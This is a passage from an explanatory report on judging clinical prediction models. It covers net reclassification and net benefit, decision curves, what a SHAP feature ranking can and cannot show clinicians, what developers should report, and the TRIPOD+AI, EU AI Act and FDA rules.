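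A third measure, the integrated discrimination improvement, does take the size of the changes into account. It is the increase in the gap between the average predicted risks of patients with and without the outcome. But Van Calster and colleagues classify that gap as improper, meaning that a model with incorrect probabilities can score better than one with the true probabilities.

Significance tests for the NRI are also unreliable. *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement* cites warnings that values below 0.01 can be statistically significant and that the original variance formula may be wrong. The number of categories also affects the result. *A methodology review on the incremental prognostic value of computed tomography biomarkers* covers studies that added heart scans to the standard risk score, and the largest NRIs came from those with three cut-offs. About two-thirds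 of the studies drew strong conclusions from the NRI, and many did not report its separate components. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* notes criticism of both versions of the NRI.

### Net benefit

Net benefit weighs correct and incorrect decisions by their consequences. For a threshold t and n patients, the formula is

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

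The last factor, the harm of one false positive relative to the benefit of one true positive, is 1/9 at a threshold of 10%. ADNEX had 414 true positives and 164 false positives among 894 women, so its net benefit was 0.463 − 0.183/9 = 0.44. The net benefit would have been 0.43 if every woman had been given the more extensive surgery and zero if none had.

Despite its AUC of 0.91, ADNEX is only slightly better at this threshold than operating extensively on everybody. It would spare 296 women with benign tumours from extensive surgery but miss 20 cancers. If missing one cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary operations, sparing 296 women makes up for about 33 missed cancers, which is more than the 20 ADNEX would miss.

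A marker with a low AUC can also have a positive net benefit. The rare marker in the earlier example has an AUC of 0.57. The 2% of patients who carry it have an 80% risk of disease, and everybody else has a 10% risk. The table shows the net number of true positives per 10,000 patients when doctors treat only the carriers and when they treat everybody.

| Threshold for treatment | Treat carriers only | Treat everybody |
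|---|---|---|
| 5% | 158 | 674 |
| 10% | 156 | 156 |
| 20% | 150 | −1,075 |
| 50% | 120 | −7,720 |

If the treatment is so safe that doctors would give it to patients with a 5% risk, the marker is useless because everyone should be treated. If the treatment is justified only when the risk reaches 20% or 50%, treating only carriers of the marker is better than treating everyone or no one.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries suggested a range of 5% to 40%, and the model had a higher net benefit than either default across that range. To show that a new feature adds value, a developer would plot the models with and without it on the same chart. Even a clear advantage is only an estimate of what would happen if doctors followed the model. Measuring the effect on patients' health would require a trial.

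### What clinicians may conclude from a top rank

A clinician who sees a feature at the top of a marginal SHAP chart can conclude that this model's output depends heavily on it. The predictions may be wrong if the value is missing or the laboratory changes its method. Sample timing can matter just as much, as it did for prolactin.

A new assay can make predicted risks wrong without changing the AUC, which depends only on the order of the risks. If it raised every patient's predicted log-odds by 1, a correct prediction of 10% would become 23%. A hospital that changes an assay should also check calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks.

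A clinician cannot conclude from a feature's high rank that an abnormal value means disease or that a normal value rules it out. In the earlier examples, carbohydrate at breakfast and urine concentration both ranked highly without being associated with the disease. Even a feature that is associated with the disease may be far too inaccurate to use alone.

A high rank also does not show that changing the value would help the patient. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that a feature with a high SHAP value may be a proxy for something unmeasured. They cite a pneumonia detection model that relied on marks specific to each hospital's X-rays. Removing those marks would not cure a patient. They also advise against using SHAP values to compare individual patients from different subgroups.

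*The specificity trap in routine tumor biomarker interpretation* proposes judging each marker separately for each use. A doctor should ask whether the marker is valid for this patient, disease stage and assay, and whether the result could change a decision. By these criteria, a marker can be unsuitable for diagnosis but valuable for follow-up.

### What developers should report beside a SHAP chart

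Most of the information that would prevent these mistakes is cheap to produce, because the developer already has the data and the fitted model.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The version of SHAP, the output scale, and whether the chart uses training or test patients | Each choice can change the ranking |
| The full model's AUC and calibration in unseen patients | SHAP ranks features even when the model is no better than chance |
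| The AUC of each top feature alone, with a confidence interval | The length of a bar does not show accuracy |
| The AUC after removing each top feature and refitting | A high-ranked feature may be replaceable |
| Main effects, interactions, and correlations within the outcome groups | The feature may work only through others |
| The ranking's stability across resamples | Small differences in rank may be due to chance |
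| How the study recruited patients, and the range of each top feature | Accuracy may not carry over to other patients |
| The assay, the units and the timing of samples | Another hospital may measure the feature differently |

The third and fourth rows matter most. If a chart showed a standalone AUC of 0.50 beside the longest bar, few readers would mistake that feature for a good test. A developer who needs to know why a feature ranks high but predicts poorly alone can follow the sequence of checks in the previous section.

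Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting a model's AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks in patients with and without the outcome. They cite early advice that a validation study should include at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, though newer methods calculate the number for each model. A developer who calls a feature a biomarker should also state, as the glossary suggests, its exact identity, the tissue or fluid it comes from, a plausible biological link to the disease, and how it is measured.

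### Reporting guidelines and regulation

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, April 2024) sets out the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, a 27-item checklist that covers both regression and machine learning. It replaces a 2015 version that focused on regression. The new version is needed partly because many machine-learning models have no simple equation, and readers sometimes cannot tell which predictors a model uses.

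TRIPOD+AI defines evaluating a model as estimating its discrimination (usually the AUC), calibration and clinical utility. An importance chart shows none of these. The guideline covers studies of whole models, so a study that claims a single feature is a useful marker may need a different guideline. *REporting recommendations for tumour MARKer prognostic studies (REMARK)* is mainly for studies of one tumour marker, and Collins and colleagues list a separate guideline, STARD-AI, for the accuracy of AI-based diagnostic tests. These are reporting guidelines, so following them does not make a marker accurate.

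Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, as published in 2024, requires systems classed as high-risk to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Padmanabhan and colleagues summarize the Act's transparency rules as a duty to disclose a system's use, purpose and limitations. The Act does not prescribe SHAP or any other explanation method, and a developer could supply an importance chart without showing that any feature predicts well alone.

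The high-risk rules do not apply yet. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU gave final approval to amendments to the Act in June 2026. The amendments postponed the deadlines, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards, on quality management, so developers still lack an agreed technical standard for transparency.

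US law refers to explanations less directly. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not a medical device if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A feature-importance chart may help with that review, but a doctor who assumes the top-ranked feature predicts well on its own has not understood the basis for the recommendation.

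The FDA has also published guidance on AI more generally. In 2021 it and the Canadian and British regulators jointly issued principles for good machine-learning practice, and in January 2025 it published draft guidance with seven steps for assessing whether an AI model is credible.
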